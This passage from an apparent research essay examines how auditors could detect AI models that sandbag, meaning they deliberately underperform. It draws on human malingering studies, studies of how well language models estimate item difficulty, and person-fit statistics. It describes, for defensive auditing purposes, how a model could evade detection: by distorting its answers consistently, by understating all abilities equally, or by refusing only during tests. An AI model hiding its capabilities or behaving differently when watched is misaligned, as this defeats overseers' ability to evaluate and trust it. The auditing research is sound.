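People often fail to feign an impairment convincingly because they don't know what a real one looks like. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* describes a 100-item reasoning test by Frederick and Foster. Performance normally falls gradually as items get harder, but people who feigned a deficit scored below chance on easy items and moved towards chance on hard ones. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* describes a memory test that seems difficult, so feigners who don't know how easy it is do badly, while even patients with significant brain damage usually do well.

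Feigners also have trouble keeping a deficit consistent between tasks. *The Dyad-Adaptive Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test (DA-PASAT)* reports an experiment in which many people pretending to have a brain injury did badly on a mental arithmetic test but too well in the training beforehand. Among people with abnormal test scores, good training performance identified 87% of the feigners, but also 31% of the controls. According to the paper, someone who didn't know how training and test performance are normally related would find it difficult to match them.

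To pass as a weaker honest model, an AI system must similarly predict which questions such a model would fail. Suppose a system that could pass every item on the earlier 24-item test imitates an average one. If its difficulty estimates have the right spread but correlate only 0.5 with the real difficulties, it will fail many easy items and pass many hard ones, and lz would flag it about 74% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, lz would flag it 17% of the time on 24 items and 54% on 250. Longer tests therefore help the auditor even when the system estimates difficulty quite well, provided the item parameters are accurate.

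Three studies have tested how well language models estimate question difficulty. Li and colleagues asked 21 models to rate questions from four exams whose difficulty for students was known. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, 2026) had models label questions from a college-admission reading and writing test as easy, medium or hard. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, 2026) used licensing questions for doctors and physician assistants.

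| Study | Questions | Model | Rank correlation with difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Four exams | Average of 21 models | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | Four exams | GPT-4.1 (the best) | 0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reading and writing | GPT-4.1 | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reading and writing | GPT-5 | 0.46 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reading and writing | GPT-5.4 | 0.40 |
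| Xiong and colleagues | Doctors | Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Physician assistants | Claude Opus 5 | 0.49 |

Most of these correlations are modest. Xiong and colleagues matched Claude Opus 5 with a method that combines several open models' judgments of which of two questions is harder, data on how the models answered, and simple features of the questions. On the doctors' questions, their method's correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the best system in a 2024 competition that used the same items. Prediction is improving but still far from accurate.

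Wang and colleagues emphasize that capable models underestimate difficulty. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy. Consistent distortion, however, depends more on ranking the questions correctly than on judging their absolute difficulty. A system that judges every question to be one unit too easy makes the same error throughout, which leaves no misfit. GPT-5's labels agreed much less with the real ones than GPT-4.1's did, yet its rank correlation was nearly as high. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) also found useful rankings but biased difficulty levels for ten models on Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

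These studies measure difficulty for people, but an auditor's calibration sample consists of models. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions for models from the questions' text, and a small language model explained only 13% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. A larger model might extract more from the same text, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that no method could recover most of the difficulty from it. Li and colleagues found that models' difficulty ratings agreed more with each other than with difficulty for people, which suggests that models might be better at predicting each other's mistakes than students'.

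Models also have limited ability to predict their own mistakes. In the same study, their difficulty ratings barely distinguished the questions they got wrong from those they got right, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.56, but the ratings were meant to describe difficulty for students. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

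Overconfidence has persisted in 2026 models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the predicted success rate on computer tasks exceeded the real one by 13 to 41 percentage points. An overconfident system might miss the score it was aiming for, but its answers can still be consistent if it is equally overconfident about everything. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits several current risks from misaligned models, but that models' self-knowledge could improve rapidly.

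Models are also bad at playing weaker students. GPT-5 answered 97.6% of college-admission reading and writing questions correctly without a role and 97.8% when Li and colleagues told it to answer as a weak student. Van der Weij and colleagues got models to underperform by asking them directly, so this is a failure of role-play.

All this evidence concerns what models can do when prompted. A system rewarded in training for passing audits might learn to answer consistently without being able to state how difficult any question is, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer distribution of an honest one. The literature on person fit is public and may be in a model's training data,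 and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' audit also assumes public item parameters. Auditors therefore have some reason to keep their items and parameters private, but doing so makes their work harder for others to check.

### Three systems

A system that hides only its knowledge of virology is the best case for person-fit statistics. If the test mixes virology with other subjects and the comparison models are suitable, the system will unexpectedly fail a cluster of virology questions. The auditor then has to find out whether the system is hiding the knowledge or lacks it. She can investigate by varying the stakes or asking the developer what was in the training data.

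If a system understates all its abilities equally, its answers fit the item response model as well as those of a weaker honest system. Even thousands of items would only make the estimate of its false θ more precise. An earlier estimate can reveal the change if the earlier test used the same protocol and the system answered it honestly. If the system has understated its abilities since its first test, there is no honest result to compare with, and the auditor needs evidence from outside the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* mentions work by Tice and colleagues, who recovered hidden abilities by injecting noise into a model, but an outside auditor who can only send questions can't do this.

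The third system refuses every kind of harmful request throughout the test but would help with the same requests in ordinary use. Its test answers are consistent because its behavior changes only between the two settings, and the auditor has data only from the test. A strict and honest model might give the same test answers and go on refusing afterwards. Any statistic calculated from the test alone has the same value for both systems, so no cutoff, mixture model or longer test can separate them. Person-fit statistics have the same limitation in human testing, where they can't identify an applicant who is truly diligent during the selection process and stops making an effort once hired.

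To detect the third system, the auditor needs answers from both settings. The auditor could place test requests among ordinary ones and compare the system's refusals there with its refusals in the official test. This works only if the system treats the hidden requests as real. Otherwise, both sets of answers come from the test setting.
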